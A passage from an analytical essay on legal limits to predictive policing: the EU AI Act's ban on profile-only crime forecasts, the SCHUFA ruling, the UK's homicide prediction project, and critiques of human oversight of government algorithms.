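A police force can't make a banned profile legal by adding a token fact about the person. The Commission requires any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The clearest case is the article's own exemption for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Usually this means police already have reasonable suspicion. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of online group chats in which the two discussed buying weapons. Officers may then use AI that combines the suspects' number-plate records with forecasts of where crime will happen.

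The US Border Patrol searches number-plate records for odd journeys and then looks for a reason to stop the driver. A European force would struggle to defend that method, because EU law treats analysing a person's movements as profiling, and an odd journey may not link the driver to a crime. Nothing linked Alek Schott to one when he was stopped this way on his drive home from an oilfield.

The Commission is much more generous to courts. It would let a judge use a tool like the PSA at a detention hearing, and it allows AI to support decisions about early release from prison. These examples don't fit the wording of the exemption very well. A judge who wants to know whether Cole will offend again isn't assessing his involvement in the car theft, and the verifiable facts are about that theft rather than a different crime that may never happen. A forecast about Cole would therefore be legal because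 he had been charged, but illegal for an equally risky person whom nobody had accused, a distinction Mayson's parity principle rejects.

The Commission could reply that the detention decision isn't based on a profile alone, because the judge also has evidence and a hearing. But in the article, "solely" describes the basis of the risk assessment, and the tool may have calculated its score from personal data alone. A court could read the ban more strictly. The guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the article means.

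Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented and decentralised. The fines threaten software companies more obviously than police forces, because the act lets each country decide how far to fine public bodies. An amending law known as the Omnibus adds two banned practices from December 2026, bringing the total to ten, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

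### When the score is the decision

The Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted in 2016, governs how police and criminal courts use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law may authorise exceptions, but it must include safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race or health.

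The directive and the AI Act both use the word "solely", but in the AI Act it refers to the information behind a forecast, and in the directive to whether a human takes part in the decision. Suppose an officer reads a forecast based only on someone's nationality and debts, considers it carefully and decides for himself whether to visit. His force may comply with the directive, but it still breaks the AI Act by using the tool.

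A ruling about credit scores suggests that a police force wouldn't always comply with the directive by having an officer sign whatever the computer recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only sent information to lenders, who decided for themselves.

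The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions in terms much like the directive's. The court held that calculating a score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that calculated the score would have no duty to explain it, and the bank wouldn't know how to. Loomis similarly could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his score.

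The ruling doesn't automatically extend to police and criminal courts, because the GDPR leaves most of their work to the directive. But the two laws are worded so similarly that a defendant would have a good argument for applying the ruling. He would need to show that officials drew strongly on his score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the Court of Justice relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved. The Court of Justice didn't have to work out whether banks would have refused the same people without the score. The equivalent question about VioGén's ratings is still unanswered. Commissioners in Dane County departed from the PSA's recommendations fairly often, so a defendant there would have a weaker argument than a SCHUFA customer.

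If a court treated a risk score as a decision, the score would be illegal unless legislation authorised it and protected the people scored. This would be true even if the tool's designers showed that its forecasts were accurate or described them as advice.

### The UK's homicide project

The AI Act doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, but a British project shows how much the ban depends on what officials do with a forecast. The Ministry of Justice began work on the Homicide Prediction Project in January 2023. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* revealed it to the public in 2025, using documents the civil liberties group had obtained under freedom of information law. The ministry has since renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is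 based on ‘racist’ data*.

The Ministry of Justice had explained its purpose in a reply to Statewatch, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It already had a tool that estimates an offender's chance of committing a seriously harmful crime within two years, and it wanted to know whether newer methods and local police data would improve its forecasts. It said the work was "for research purposes only" and that officials would not use the results to make decisions about individuals. The models covered people who had at least one conviction from before 2015 and a full assessment by probation staff. The data came from probation, prison and national police records, and from Greater Manchester Police.

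#### Whose data the ministry used

Statewatch reports that the Manchester force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The data also covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, and the ministry expected these "health markers" to have significant predictive power. But the ministry told Statewatch that it had acquired police data only for its group of convicted people. ZME Science's *UK is testing a murder prediction tool and it's seriously alarming* quotes a spokesperson who later repeated to The Guardian that the data concerned convicted offenders.

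These accounts may be partly compatible. If a man convicted in 2012 was stabbed in 2016, the ministry could use the police record of him as a victim without using data on anyone who had never been convicted. But if being stabbed or harming himself raised his score, he would look more dangerous because of things he had suffered.

The word "homicide" is also misleading. The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* lists 58 kinds of offence, including murder and manslaughter but also grievous bodily harm, arson that endangers life and giving someone poison with intent to annoy. Staff chose crimes that caused deaths or near-misses, then left out most deaths caused by driving, partly because they thought those offenders were different enough to make the model less accurate. Serious assaults are far more common than killings, so most people with a high score would probably be more likely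 to injure someone badly than to kill, which a probation officer who saw only the word "homicide" might not realise.

#### Whether the ban would apply

As the ministry describes it, the project would probably be legal under the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before anyone puts a system into service. But Statewatch found that the ministry's documents also refer to "future operationalisation", so it also matters how the Act would apply if officials began to use the model.

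Probation officers might use the model as one input in deciding how closely to supervise a man convicted of wounding. The ban probably wouldn't apply, because this would resemble the Commission's early-release example, in which AI supports a human assessment of past offences and later behaviour. The act would instead class the model as high risk. Officials would then have to assign trained overseers who understood its limits and had the authority to stop using it.

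Suppose Manchester police ran the same model on everyone in their files and visited the 500 people with the highest scores. Some would be in the files only because they had once witnessed a crime or gone missing, and their forecasts would rest on profiling alone. The ban would very likely apply to those forecasts, even if the model ranked witnesses as accurately as it ranked offenders. It is less clear whether the ban would cover someone with an old conviction. His conviction is an objective fact linked to a crime, but he has already been punished for that crime, and the conviction gives police no reason to suspect him of another.

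The Ministry of Justice seems to have recognised the danger of wider use. In its *Full Risk Assessment*, staff planned to delete the police data at the end of the project and to make clear that nobody should expect to apply the work "at police level". They rated the chance that the public would disagree with the project's aim at the lowest of five levels, and responded to that risk by noting that the Prime Minister's office had commissioned the project. The commission gives the project some authority, but citizens can't influence a project they haven't heard of. The ministry had also not reviewed the project internally by October 2024, according to its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024).

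### UK law on automated decisions

The UK loosened its rules on automated decisions while the EU was banning some forecasts. The Data Protection Act 2018 originally followed the EU directive in prohibiting police from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced those provisions, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026.

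Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), that prohibition now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about race or health, and a person's explicit consent now also lifts it. Police may automate other significant decisions if they tell the person, let him respond and contest the decision, and give him access to a human. They can skip these steps where necessary to avoid harming an investigation or the prevention of crime, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect might never learn that a computer had decided something about him. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), a guide from the data protection regulator, confirms that police may now make automated decisions "in more circumstances".

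More than 30 civil society groups objected before the law passed. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing* quotes their warning that police could automate decisions based on postcodes or regional accents. These don't count as sensitive data, though a postcode can be a fairly good guide to someone's race. The new law includes one useful safeguard. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider how far it was reached by profiling, so having a person sign off on the result may not be enough. But the law lets a minister define meaningful involvement by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

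Siân Berry, a Green MP, proposed a ban for England and Wales in 2025 that was broader than the EU's, since it would also cover forecasts based on location or past criminal behaviour. The difference would be large in practice. Computer Weekly cites an Amnesty International report that found 32 UK police forces using forecasts of places and 11 using forecasts about people. The EU's ban would allow the forecasts of places and some of those about people.

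### Whether human oversight corrects anything

The EU and UK rules all treat some uses of a tool as acceptable because a human is involved. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, argues that this reliance on humans is a mistake. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the officer who accepted the score, though the agency chose the tool and a company built it.

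The Loomis ruling fits Green's description, since the court listed its doubts about COMPAS but still allowed its use. The evidence on judges' overrides also partly supports him.

One reply is that a human can correct errors that no algorithm could find, such as counting against Cole a hearing he missed while in hospital. Green could accept this, because he objects to treating people's presence as proof that a tool is safe, not to involving them in decisions. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public could then review the proposal before the agency went ahead. An agency could gather some of that evidence by putting deliberately wrong scores into training cases and counting how many its officers notice. If they noticed few, the agency should not cite their oversight as a safeguard.

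Defenders of the AI Act have a better reply, which is that its exemption requires both a human to make the final decision and verifiable facts about a crime that the officer already has. A court can check whether those facts existed without guessing how much attention the officer paid to the score. The Court of Justice imposed a similar requirement in a 2022 case about software that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Staff must review each match individually, using objective criteria, before anyone acts on it.

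This reply works well for police who have reasonable suspicion before they consult a tool, but less well for the detention hearing, where knowing the facts about the theft does not make it easier for the judge to assess a forecast of the next crime. Green's criticism therefore applies most strongly to the uses of AI that the Commission treats most leniently.

### The warnings police would lose

Police forces that use these tools argue that forecasts help them direct limited resources. The Commission accepts that the tools can help forces to detect and deter crime early. If some future attackers have no record and give no sign of their plans, a profile might be the only warning available. A ban on profile-only forecasts would deny police that warning, which would be hard to explain to a victim's family.

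Such a warning would usually be of little use, because deadly attacks are so rare that nearly everyone the profile flagged would be harmless, as with VioGén's scale for killings. Police could search the list for people who had bought weapons or made threats, but such facts can justify an investigation without the profile.

The objection is more persuasive when police use a forecast only to offer help. Inviting a teenager to a job-training scheme doesn't treat him as guilty, and he can refuse, so the reasoning in recital 42 hardly seems to apply. Yet the article bans the forecast whatever officials plan to do with it. Legislators could defend this by pointing to Pasco County, where the sheriff's office also described its school list as a way to help. Once police have a list, outsiders can't easily control how they use it. Under the ban, youth workers can still offer the training to everyone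 in the neighbourhood, or to young people whom a forecast identifies as likely to be shot.
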